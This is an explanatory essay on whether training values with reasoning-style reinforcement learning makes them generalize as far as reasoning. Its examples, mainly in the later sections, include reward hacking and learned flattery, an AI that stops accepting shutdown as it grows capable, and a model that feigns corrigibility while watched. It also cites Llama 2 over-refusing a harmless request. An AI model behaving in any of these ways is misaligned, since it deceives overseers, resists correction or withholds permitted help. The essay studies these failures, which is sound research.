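# Does training values with the reinforcement learning used for reasoning make them generalize as far as reasoning does?

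## The generalization gap and the two kinds of training

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training, much of which now consists of reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces outputs that receive scores, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use RL to make models better at mathematics, programming and other work whose answers a program can check. They also use it to instil values such as honesty and openness to correction.

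Both uses depend on generalization, because training can't cover everything users will later ask. Capability generalization is how well a model's skills hold up on tasks unlike those in training. Alignment generalization is how well its intended conduct and aims hold up in situations unlike those in training. Many AI safety researchers expect capability to generalize further than alignment, and this claimed difference is the generalization gap. Some researchers now argue that the gap would close if developers trained values with the same RL they use for reasoning, at the same scale.

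### Two readings of the gap

The idea that an agent's skills can generalize when its goal does not is older than reasoning models. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a simple video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still cleared the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

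Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new setting, but its path is easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of a policy with no goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond RL to any kind of learning, and applies it when a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits a different goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to distinguish this failure from incompetence in new situations. If a system plans by predicting the results of its actions and then rating those results, better predictions will make it less incompetent. But if its ratings are biased, better predictions will also make it more effective at reaching the wrong goal.

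Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, expanded the worry into a general claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He argued that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about effective thinking, but nothing comparable leads a system to adopt the right aims.

People who repeat the claim can mean two different things by it. One is that skills such as forming accurate beliefs work in a wider range of environments than traits such as honesty or niceness do. The other is about training. If developers train a system with human feedback on varied tasks, hoping for both general skill and robust good conduct, by default they get only the skill. In October 2023, a participant in the discussion under *New roles on my team*, a job advertisement from the funder Open Philanthropy, drew this distinction and asked another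 participant, who had made the claim, which meaning was intended. The second participant confirmed that it was the one about training.

CoinRun shows how the property reading and the training reading differ. The agent's habit of running to the right carried over to new levels as well as its skill at jumping did. But training had produced the wrong habit, because running right and reaching the coin had always earned the same reward. Similarly, a truly honest model might stay honest everywhere, which would count against the property reading, even if most attempts to train one failed.

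The two readings call for different evidence. To test the property reading, a researcher would put one model in increasingly unfamiliar situations and record how quickly its skills and its conduct decline. To test the training reading, the researcher would compare the models that different training runs produce. The proposal to train values the way developers train reasoning responds to the training reading. Experiments rarely separate the two readings cleanly, though. If a model deceives users on an unfamiliar test, it may have learned a fragile kind of honesty, or it may have learned only something that looked like honesty in training.

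### How a reasoning model learns from checked answers

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek described in unusual detail how it trained two such models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simpler of them, R1-Zero, went straight from pre-training to RL. Each round of its training worked roughly like this:

1. The model received a problem and wrote 16 complete answers to it. The answers differed because text generation involves chance.
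2. A verifier scored each answer. A verifier is a program or reference answer that decides whether an output is correct. For mathematics it compared the model's final result with the known one, and for programming it ran the model's code on a set of test cases.
3. The algorithm compared each score with the average for the group.
4. It raised the probability of the answers that scored above the average and lowered the probability of those below it.

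The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and the number it computes in the third step is the advantage of an answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the simplest case, in which the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the group mean is 0.5. Each score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two correct answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and the two wrong ones get (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on the convention used for the standard deviation. Statisticians often divide by the number of items minus one when they estimate it, which would make the advantages here about ±0.87.

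If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the useful problems are those it solves some of the time. The division also changes how much each problem counts. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this extra weight on lopsided groups as a bias, and reports a proposal to drop the division. However, dropping it would give less weight to rare successes on hard problems, and those may be just what the model should learn from.

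GRPO then applies the advantage to the whole answer. Every word of a correct answer becomes more likely, including any mistaken steps, because DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and a required format. To keep the changes small, GRPO caps how much one update can gain from changing an answer's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 problems in each, and produced about 5.3 million scored answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

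The main alternative to RL is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or by another model. The difference matters for generalization because supervised fine-tuning has the model copy text it might never have produced. In RL the model learns only from its own attempts, so training mostly changes how often it does things it could already do. Developers usually combine the two methods, as DeepSeek did for its main model, R1, by alternating supervised and RL stages.

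### How developers train values

No test case can establish that a reply is considerate or fair, so developers first relied on people's judgments. In RL from human feedback, people read two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred reply higher than the other. During RL, the reward model scores each new reply, as the verifier would in a reasoning run. People therefore don't have to read millions of replies, but the model being trained with RL learns from a prediction of human judgment.

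Developers have since handed much of the judging to models as well. For R1's helpfulness training, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare pairs of replies. It ran each comparison four times with the order of the replies randomised, averaged the results, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. For safety, it assembled 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and trained a separate reward model on those labels.

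A more direct method is to use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's output, usually against a list of written criteria called a rubric. For a question about medication, a rubric might add points for admitting uncertainty and deduct them for inventing a dosage. The criteria often come from a general document about how the model should behave. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods of this kind. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own outputs according to a written set of principles, and AI feedback then reinforces those principles. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns to reason through a written safety specification before it answers.

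Once a grader has produced a number, the rest of the loop can stay the same. The model writes several replies, the grader scores them, and GRPO computes the advantages. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, tiny differences in score can produce large advantages. Suppose a grader gives four replies the scores 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62. The mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as in the example with two right and two wrong answers. A difference of 0.02, which may be noise, therefore moves the model as much as the difference between a correct proof and a failed one. A verifier that gives only 1 or 0 cannot produce such near-ties.

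### What "the same optimizer, scale and environments" would mean

The proposal to train values like reasoning has three parts, and published recipes meet them unevenly.

Using the same optimizer means that one algorithm updates the model from both kinds of score, which is easy to arrange. In R1's last RL stage, verifiers scored answers to mathematics and programming problems, reward models for helpfulness and safety scored responses to general prompts, and GRPO updated the model from both sets of scores. OpenAI's beneficial-trait RL, which Jagadeesh and colleagues tested, likewise adds rewards for traits such as truthfulness to an otherwise standard RL run.

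The same scale means a comparable amount of computation or number of scored attempts, and the recipes fall well short of that. R1's last RL stage had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the final 400. It found that more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives another reason for the late start: rewards of this kind became workable only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. In OpenAI's run, beneficial traits made up 5% of the training mix, and the researchers compared the result with a compute-matched baseline, a model trained with the same amount of computation but without the intervention. RL as a whole has meanwhile become a large expense, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025)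 puts DeepSeek's RL budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. The share for value training is still small, though a small share of such a budget may provide more of it than a whole run did a few years earlier.

The hardest part to define is "the same environments", and CoinRun shows why counting environments is not enough. The agent trained on a great variety of levels and learned to move well, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. More variation was needed in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, the agent learned to use the corner as its guide, and it kept doing so until the researchers placed the cheese at random within quite a large region. Variety therefore helps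 when it separates the intended goal from other goals that would earn the same reward. For a language model, this means training on situations in which, say, the honest reply and the pleasing reply differ.

OpenAI's conversations come closer to meeting that standard than DeepSeek's general prompts do. They cover twelve domains, including health, law and engineering, and OpenAI steered them towards competing values and conflicting interests. But they are still conversations, and OpenAI did not explicitly train good conduct during tool use, where a model runs programs or acts on other systems.

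So neither recipe tests the full proposal. If a small amount of value training generalizes widely, that still supports the proposal, since more training might do more. But if it doesn't, the proposal's defenders can fairly reply that nobody has tried it in full yet.

### A rough measure of transfer

Comparing how far skills and values generalize requires a common measure. The simplest is the transfer ratio, which is the gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on trained tasks. If training raises a model's score by 20 points on trained tasks and 10 points on untrained ones, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of zero means nothing carried over, and a negative ratio means the model got worse on the untrained tasks.

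Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a version of this ratio that they call the Transferability Index. For each test, they take the model's gain as a fraction of its starting score. They average these fractions over a group of tests, divide the average for a new group by the average for mathematics, and multiply by 100. To compare RL with supervised fine-tuning, they trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two copies to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, and GRPO, an RL method, to train the third on whether its own answers were right. On tests that need little reasoning, such as conversational question answering and instruction following, the RL copy had an index of +29.3. The other two had indices of −41.2 and −250.2, because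 they improved at mathematics but got worse on most of the other tests.

The signs in that comparison are informative, but the sizes are much less so. In the same experiment, one of the imitating copies reached an index of +741.5 on other reasoning tasks, about nine times the RL copy's +79.6. This copy had barely improved at mathematics, so the formula divided by a small number. Almost all of its gain elsewhere came from one of the four tests, a planning test called ACPBench, on which the base model scored 10.7 and the copy scored 69.3. Without ACPBench, the order reverses, and the same formula gives roughly −25 for the imitating copy and +15 for the RL copy.

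Ten points on a mathematics competition are not equivalent to ten points on a test of deception, and dividing one by the other does not make them comparable. A gain from 10 to 20 counts as a 100% increase, while a gain from 80 to 90 counts as 12.5%, although the second gain may be harder to achieve. The ratio also ignores how far each test is from the training tasks. A physics exam is similar to a mathematics exam, but there is no agreed way to decide which test of honesty is equally similar to a training conversation about health. A ratio of 0.5 for both reasoning and honesty would therefore not show that the two generalize equally far. The ratio is more reliable for comparing two training methods on the same tests, especially when no single test supplies most of the gain.

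## The argument that the same training makes values generalize as far as reasoning

The case for training values the way developers train reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. RL on varied tasks has produced reasoning that works beyond those tasks.
2. The optimizer works the same way whatever the reward stands for.
3. Developers can reward values with the same optimizer, at the same scale and in equally varied environments.
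4. Therefore, values trained in this way should generalize as far as reasoning does.

If the argument is right, values generalize less far than reasoning because developers have used a great deal of RL to train skills and very little to train values, and they could close the gap by shifting the balance toward values. Many people find the argument intuitive, according to *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire that argues against it. A model that acts smart in training usually acts smart elsewhere, so they expect a model that acts aligned in training to stay aligned elsewhere.

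### What supports the premises

The evidence that RL makes reasoning generalize is mixed. In the controlled comparison by Huan and colleagues, gains from RL on mathematics carried over to other fields. But among the existing models they examined, most of those that had become good at mathematics did not improve similarly in other fields. Values that generalize only as far as reasoning does may therefore not generalize consistently.

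The premise about the optimizer follows from how RL computes its updates. An advantage of +1 makes an honest reply more likely by the same rule that makes a correct proof more likely.

A thought experiment about games illustrates this indifference. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Suppose a programmer swaps the plus and minus signs and changes nothing else. The network has the same structure and starting weights, so before training it plays exactly as the original would. Its opponent is a copy of itself that is also being trained to lose, so it has to learn how to force the other side to deliver checkmate. After millions of games, the same learning process should produce a player that is superhumanly good at losing, as strong as the original but with the opposite aim.

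A trained AlphaZero makes very detailed judgments about which positions are good, although its reward has only three possible values. Optimists infer that a simple reward can instil rich values, so developers don't need to write out human values in full. Pessimists reply that changing one sign in this example made the system lose instead of win, so everything depends on choosing the right reward.

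*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* tests whether moral reasoning needs a different optimizer from mathematics, because moral questions often have several acceptable answers. The RL that developers use for mathematics maximizes reward, which tends to concentrate a model on whatever kind of answer scores highest. A distribution-matching algorithm instead trains the model to produce every good kind of answer, in proportion to its score. The researchers trained a small judge model to score answers against rubrics and compared both approaches on a moral reasoning benchmark called MoReBench. They expected moral reasoning to need distribution matching, but found that it did not on this benchmark. This supports using one optimizer for both purposes, though it doesn't show how far the resulting moral reasoning extends beyond the benchmark.

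Developers have only partly met the premise about rewarding values, because they train values with the same optimizer as reasoning but at a smaller scale. People sympathetic to the proposal sometimes compare current value training to a single high school ethics class. They would prefer something closer to an upbringing, with feedback about conduct on nearly everything the learner does.

Some evidence also suggests that value training outside the RL stage wears off. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on documents about AIs that behave badly, before the RL that taught it to reason. The documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs also didn't carry over to more realistic tests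 of chat and agent behaviour. If reasoning training can erase the effects of earlier training, developers have a reason to reward the values they want during the reasoning stage.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who say that value training generalizes may be making any of three claims, and each needs different support.

The weakest version of the argument claims only partial transfer, meaning that value training improves conduct in at least some situations unlike those in training. This requires only that developers have some way to reward good conduct and that some of what RL teaches carries over. It doesn't require a perfect grader or as much training as reasoning gets, and it could be true even if reasoning generalized much further. A single experiment can support it. For example, Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good conduct only in health conversations and saw improvements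 on other subjects.

The claim in the numbered argument is that values generalize as far as reasoning does (equal reach). This claim depends on all three premises in full, including the matching scale, and is hard to test without a common measure of how far skills and values generalize.

The most ambitious claim is that alignment keeps pace as models become more capable than the people and systems that oversee them. Reasoning models provide less support for this claim. A proof checker can verify proofs that are beyond any human mathematician, so the reward for proofs stays accurate as the model improves. But an overseer who can't follow what a model is doing may no longer be able to tell good conduct from bad. The claim therefore also requires either that feedback on values stays accurate past that point, or that the values a model learned earlier continue to guide it without new feedback.

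*Variance of value* considers whether developers could solve alignment with a reward exactly equal to our own utility function, meaning a perfect measure of how good each outcome is by human standards. Training with this reward might teach a model to defer to its understanding of human values in low-stakes situations, but developers would be relying on it to do the same when deciding the fate of the world. The essay calls for an argument that the lesson would extend that far. The tasks that dominate RL add to the difficulty, because human control of AI isn't at stake in a programming exercise, and a model could earn perfect scores on a million such exercises without learning to care about human control.

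So success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. A model might become more honest on every existing test and still fail in a situation that no overseer could assess.

### Millidge's case that judging is easier than doing

The argument that values generalize as far as reasoning depends on values being at least as easy to teach as skills. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that they are easier. He started from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on RL from human feedback, that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. He extended this into a general thesis, the reverse of Soares's. By alignment he mainly means the ability to judge outcomes, which he thinks is easier to learn than the ability to bring them about.

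One of Millidge's arguments comes from theoretical computer science, where checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly check that 89 × 97 is right. Millidge thinks values have a similar advantage, because we can usually tell whether a hypothetical situation would be good long before we know how to create it. The comparison is weaker for a plan whose effects nobody can see yet than for something like a written proof, where the judge can see everything that matters.

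He also argues that a judge can handle uncertainty more simply. If it doesn't know whether an outcome is good, it can assume the outcome is bad and usually do fine. An agent trying to achieve something can't do this, because it must explore to find out what works. But caution causes problems when it becomes part of training, because a model that treats every doubtful case as bad has not learned human values very well. Meta's Llama 2, for example, refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that it was unethical.

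Millidge draws some of his evidence from machine learning practice. Developers often build a reward model by adding a small network, or even a single layer, to a large language model. Millidge argues that if such a small addition can learn to score outcomes, scoring them must be easy. However, the added layer works from the large model's internal states, which already represent most of the text's meaning. Its small size is therefore better evidence for another of his points, that pre-training supplies the relevant knowledge. People discuss values constantly, so a model that learns to predict their writing learns a great deal about what they approve of. In Millidge's view, values come mostly "for free" from this process. He adds that language models already judge ethical situations about as well as people do, while AI agents struggle to pursue goals in complicated environments. He wrote this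 in May 2024, and the claim about agents weakens as they improve.

His remaining arguments are about people. Far more of us can criticise an outcome than can produce a better one, and young children know what they want well before they can get it. The example of children supports his case less than it seems to, because a child who knows what she wants may not know or care what is good for others.

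Millidge's arguments give good reason to expect that capable models will understand human values, and that developers can build decent judges from those models. They give much less reason to expect that a model will act on its understanding, because it could understand values without caring about them, just as a skilled con artist can understand honesty very well without being honest. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how values become part of an agent that learns partly by trial and error, and he leaves open which values developers should choose.

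He also warns that a reward model can have weak points, which a stronger model may find if it optimizes directly against the reward model without restraint. This caveat is important because scaling up value training means optimizing much harder against a judge. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model provides some restraint, but a longer run gives the model more chances to find the judge's errors.

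### From spreading misconduct to spreading good conduct

Another supporting argument draws on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns some narrow misconduct, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves in unrelated areas. Some researchers explain this in terms of personas, the characters a language model can take on. On their account, training on insecure code favours a harmful persona, which then shapes the model's conduct everywhere. If so, training on one good habit might favour a persona with many other good habits. Values would then be unusually easy to generalize, since developers wouldn't need to train each one in each setting. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this idea, and their summary describes the spread of good conduct from health conversations as analogous to the earlier finding that bad health data causes broad misalignment.

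The analogy between values and reasoning is reasonable, but the experiments on misconduct don't establish it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in several fields produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning it on correct advice in the same fields did not. This doesn't show whether good conduct generalizes, because GPT-4o already gave mostly good advice and had little to learn from more of it.

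Another result from the same work is more encouraging. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on harmless examples. Only 200 were needed to suppress the misalignment completely, so a little good training had a broad effect. But the model was returning to a state that its earlier training had built, which may be much easier than reaching a better one. A good persona may also be as easy to dislodge as the bad one was.

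The inference works only if models with one good trait tend to have others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this using the scores of OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large set of alignment tests. For each pair of tests, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.107. Randomly shuffling the data gave averages between about −0.02 and 0.03, so the relationship was probably real but weak. A single underlying factor could account for 28.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. This fits the idea of a shared disposition, though the factor leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of the pattern may also come from newer models improving on many tests at once for separate reasons.

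Good conduct is also held to a higher standard than misconduct when judging how far each has spread. A model's misconduct has clearly spread if it gives harmful answers to 20% of unrelated questions, but few people would say that its good conduct has spread far enough if it gives good answers to 80% of them.

Even Soares accepts partial transfer, though he rejects the claim that alignment keeps pace. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts disaster from superintelligent AI. On the book's website, under the heading *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they treat the result as mildly good news, because developers may be able to tune a model on one kind of good behaviour and get several, which would make relatively weak AIs more useful. But they deny that this helps much with superintelligence, because the model's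 concept of goodness may only correlate with real goodness and need not control what the model does.

### The two missing assumptions

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true, because using the same optimizer gives equal results only if the reward signals are equally good and the targets equally learnable.

The reversed game meets both conditions. The rules of chess determine the loser as reliably as the winner, and both aims involve the same board and moves. If the programmer instead wanted the program to play beautifully, the optimizer would be the same, but someone would have to score beauty, and the program would learn to produce whatever that judge rewarded.

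The kind of error in a reward matters more than the number of errors. Suppose a grader should give honest replies 1 and dishonest replies 0, but gets 10% of its scores wrong at random. Honest replies will average 0.9 and dishonest ones 0.1, so training still favours honesty, only more slowly. Now suppose the grader errs only in the 10% of conversations where a user wants praise, and there it always scores a flattering lie above an honest reply. Its error rate may be no higher, but every update from those conversations rewards flattery, and longer training makes the habit stronger. Scaling up RL therefore helps values only to the extent that the graders' errors aren't systematic.

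Even a perfect grader doesn't determine what the model learns from its scores. The *Deep Value Benchmark* isolates this problem with preference data in which a moral principle always appears together with a superficial feature. For instance, a user might consistently choose the option that avoids harm, and that option might always be in formal language. A model that had learned only to prefer formal language would fit the data just as well as one that had learned to avoid harm. More examples of the same kind won't separate the two, as with the coin that always lay at the end of the level. Proponents can answer that this is a reason for more varied environments, which the proposal already includes. But developers have to know which features to vary, and a value such as fairness can coincide with many features that nobody has thought to vary.

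The Goodfire essay gives a reason to think that training mistakes do less harm to skills than to values. If a developer means to train a model on weather records and accidentally uses the Spanish Wikipedia, the model will be worse at recalling the weather than the developer hoped, but it will still have learned something useful and may be more capable overall. A mistake in value training doesn't bring a similar benefit. If a developer means to reward sincerity and accidentally rewards agreeableness, the model may become more agreeable instead.

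## The argument that values are a different kind of thing from skills

Some critics of the proposal think that, because of what skills and values are, a mistake in the reward does more harm to a model's values than to its skills. If they are right, training both with the same RL won't make them generalize equally far. Scaling up RL could even widen the gap, since it would make the model more capable without correcting the errors in its aims.

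### Soares's explanation

Soares wrote in 2022 that he expects capabilities to generalize further than alignment because good capabilities form something like an "attractor well", a region that a system tends to slide into once it gets close. He argues that different training tasks teach common lessons about thinking, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every particular sum. But the well doesn't determine what the system optimizes for. Two equally good planners can want opposite things, like the chess program and its reversed twin. Soares sees no comparable well that would draw a system's aims towards the ones its developers prefer.

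Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in a passage that the researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Yudkowsky wrote that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Nothing similar happens to a system whose aims fit the training cases but go wrong elsewhere.

Soares adds that an AI can lose the good behavior it learned in training as it becomes more capable. He imagines a company that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs pursue objectives written in English, let operators remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. Then one system becomes highly capable in fields far from its training, which Soares calls the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs help with any aim, but its training to accept shutdown fails, because a system can't achieve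 much once it is switched off.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it did so through drives such as hunger and sexual desire. When people later learned how reproduction works, they invented condoms instead of making it their goal to leave more descendants. Byrnes thinks natural selection is too unlike AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it, so he replaces it with an imaginary designer called Ev. She gives humans their drives, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and returns in 2025 to find people taking hormonal birth control and exploring video game worlds indoors. Her drives produced the behaviour she wanted until people created options she hadn't foreseen.

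Others draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same history, since humans haven't died out and most still want children. Ev also left her creations alone for 100,000 years, while developers can watch theirs. Byrnes agrees that supervision makes a big difference, but he doubts that people will keep up with AIs that develop new ideas on their own. The comparison is also weaker for value training because developers can at least try to reward honesty itself. Ev rewarded sweet tastes and punished injury, but she never rewarded a concern for descendants as such.

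### Which motives training favours

The Goodfire essay, published in August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a sudden leap in ability. It starts from the loss, the number that training pushes down, which in RL corresponds to a higher reward as it falls. General skill lowers almost any loss, so developers can get it from badly designed tasks. A game that is much harder than its designers expected may still teach a model to stay coherent over a long session, and even cheating a good verifier takes intelligence and persistence.

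Aligned motives lower the loss only if the loss measures what the developers want. The essay describes a hypothetical model with something like human empathy that is working through calculus problems. It spends some of its reasoning on whether doing so much calculus is the best way to do good, or on whether its overseers think it virtuous. A model with a stranger motive that happens to suit total concentration on ten million calculus problems scores slightly better, so training favours the stranger motive.

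The same thing can happen when developers reward conduct directly. An aligned model probably wouldn't tell graders everything they wanted to hear, so it could score lower than one that did. Developers may not recognise aligned behaviour in the situations they train on. According to the essay, this problem will probably grow as training shifts to long, open-ended tasks, where developers find it harder to guess how a model with good motives would behave and score.

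The calculus example probably overstates the pressure against good motives. Under R1-Zero's rewards, a model that worried about virtue for a few lines and then got the answer right would have lost no reward. Worrying reduces reward only if it causes mistakes or uses up limited space for text. But this kind of training doesn't favour good motives either. Developers would have to add rewards that do, and those rewards would reflect the errors of whoever or whatever assigns them.

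The contrast is also weaker for narrow skills, such as reciting weather records, because a badly designed task can fail to teach them as easily as it can fail to teach honesty. The contrast is therefore between particular values and general ability, which a wide range of tasks can teach. It would shrink if a wide range of tasks turned out to teach good character too.

### A faulty habit and a faulty wish

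The essay's other argument is about what happens after training has gone slightly wrong. Suppose most logarithm problems in a model's training data happen to have answers beginning with 2. The model learns a sound general method for calculating logarithms, but also a habit of making the first digit a 2.

Such a model might give the natural logarithm of 50 as 2.912 instead of about 3.912. A quick check would expose the mistake, because raising *e* to the power 2.912 gives about 18.4. If the model doesn't check, the error is likely to cause trouble later. In the essay's example, it spoils the model's simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm. Because its goal is a working simulation, the model traces the fault to the logarithm and ignores its habit when it tries again, without a trainer having to notice the error.

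Suppose that training meant to teach niceness also rewards some flattery. The model comes to value doing things that seem nice, and also making people psychologically dependent on it when it can. As with the logarithms, it has learned a mixture of what its developers wanted and something they didn't. The model may even notice that it wants people to depend on it, but noticing this doesn't give it a reason to stop wanting it. The model wants users to keep coming back, and wanting that doesn't make any calculation fail.

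The wish for dependence is one of the model's aims, unlike the habit about logarithms, which gets in the way of them. The model might still revise its wishes, but it would judge them by the wishes it already has. It might drop the flattery, but it might also drop the niceness, or merge the two into a new trait that leads to very different behavior.

The essay finds the same difference in people. Adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but hurts a student taking a mathematics test. Students want to do well, so they learn to stay calm. Contraception separates sex from reproduction, yet few people see their continuing desire for sex as a fault to correct.

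However, this kind of self-correction doesn't automatically last. Byrnes points out that a person who discovers a mistaken belief can discard it for good. The models available when he wrote could build on a correction only within the text they were working on, unless developers trained them further. RL can make a correction last, because a model that catches its logarithm error is rewarded for the right answer. RL could also make the correction last when a model catches itself flattering a user, if the grader scores the unflattering reply higher. The difference between the two faults is therefore clearest when the reward is wrong or training has stopped.

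The argument applies fully to errors in a model's aims, but less to errors in carrying them out. A model may sincerely aim to be honest and still mislead a user with an answer that is literally true. If the user then acts on a false belief, the model can learn from the failure and explain itself better next time, much as it can correct errors in arithmetic.

### Values as concepts

Some optimists reply that a language model's values needn't resemble hunger or sexual desire. Genes have room to specify only fairly simple drives, tied to sensations such as sweetness and pain. A language model learns concepts such as honesty from a vast amount of text, and concepts apply to situations that nobody has met. If training ties the model's conduct to its concept of care, the model can judge itself by that concept. It could then recognise that making users dependent is a failure of care and treat any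 wish to do so as a mistake.

OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment gives this reply some support. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside a model that grew stronger when misaligned behaviour appeared. They could make the model less aligned by strengthening the pattern and more aligned by weakening it. A shared internal representation can therefore affect conduct on many subjects at once. If so, Soares's free parameter may have a few natural settings, such as a broadly decent character and a broadly harmful one, and good character would be a broader target than the Goodfire essay assumes. But the experiment can't establish that the decent character matches human values in situations that no researcher has examined.

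A model also has to attach its motives to the right concept, such as being kind rather than seeming kind. A capable model can reason fluently about either, but understanding a concept doesn't give the model a motive to act on it. Soares writes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make a smarter chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands evolution.

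Byrnes also argues that a system that keeps learning will revise its concepts, which may make a once-clear aim ambiguous. He asks how Ev would feel if people replaced their DNA with a different, cancer-proof molecule. This would be a catastrophe if she wanted them to spread their genes in the form of DNA, but she might be pleased if any similar molecule would do. Both aims would have led her to design the same humans 100,000 years earlier, so their early behaviour couldn't have revealed which aim she had.

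Developers could try to train models on such cases in advance. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests including decisions such as whether to evade human control, and how to run the world if the chance arises. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, this could distinguish good aims from imitations of them. But the essay warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. A model that recognizes that a chance to take over the world is invented may learn only how its developers want it to answer.

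### The basin of corrigibility

Another reply proposes an outside reference for values, which the Goodfire essay says they lack. In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. He argues that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible.

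Christiano argues that most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. On this view, developers don't need to get an agent's values exactly right, because any agent that starts close enough will move closer. Christiano calls the range of acceptable starting points a broad basin of attraction. He compares such an agent to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a small stumble does no lasting harm.

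A corrigible model that noticed its wish to make users dependent would expect its developers to object, and it could tell them about the wish. The wish would then obstruct something the model wants, just as the habit about logarithms did. Christiano thinks such objections are easy to predict, because a system doesn't need a detailed theory of human preferences to know that people dislike being deceived, or that they want a robot to stop when they press the off button. More intelligent systems should be even better at predicting this.

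The Goodfire essay replies that wanting to have the values one's trainers intended is itself a desire, which trainers must first instill in the model, and cleanly enough that it dominates the model's decisions. Training that accidentally teaches a model to value seeming nice might also teach it to value seeming correctable. Such a model would accept every correction while its overseers were watching but keep its wish for dependence. Its skill at predicting the overseers' objections would help it avoid those objections.

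Max Harms, in *0. CAST* (2024), accepts part of each position. He denies that corrigibility will emerge automatically when developers train a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. But he expects a nearly corrigible system to help its creators modify it further, because almost every other useful goal gives a system a reason to protect that goal from change. He therefore proposes making corrigibility a system's only goal. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested the idea. OpenAI's beneficial-trait RL rewards openness to correction, but as one trait among several.

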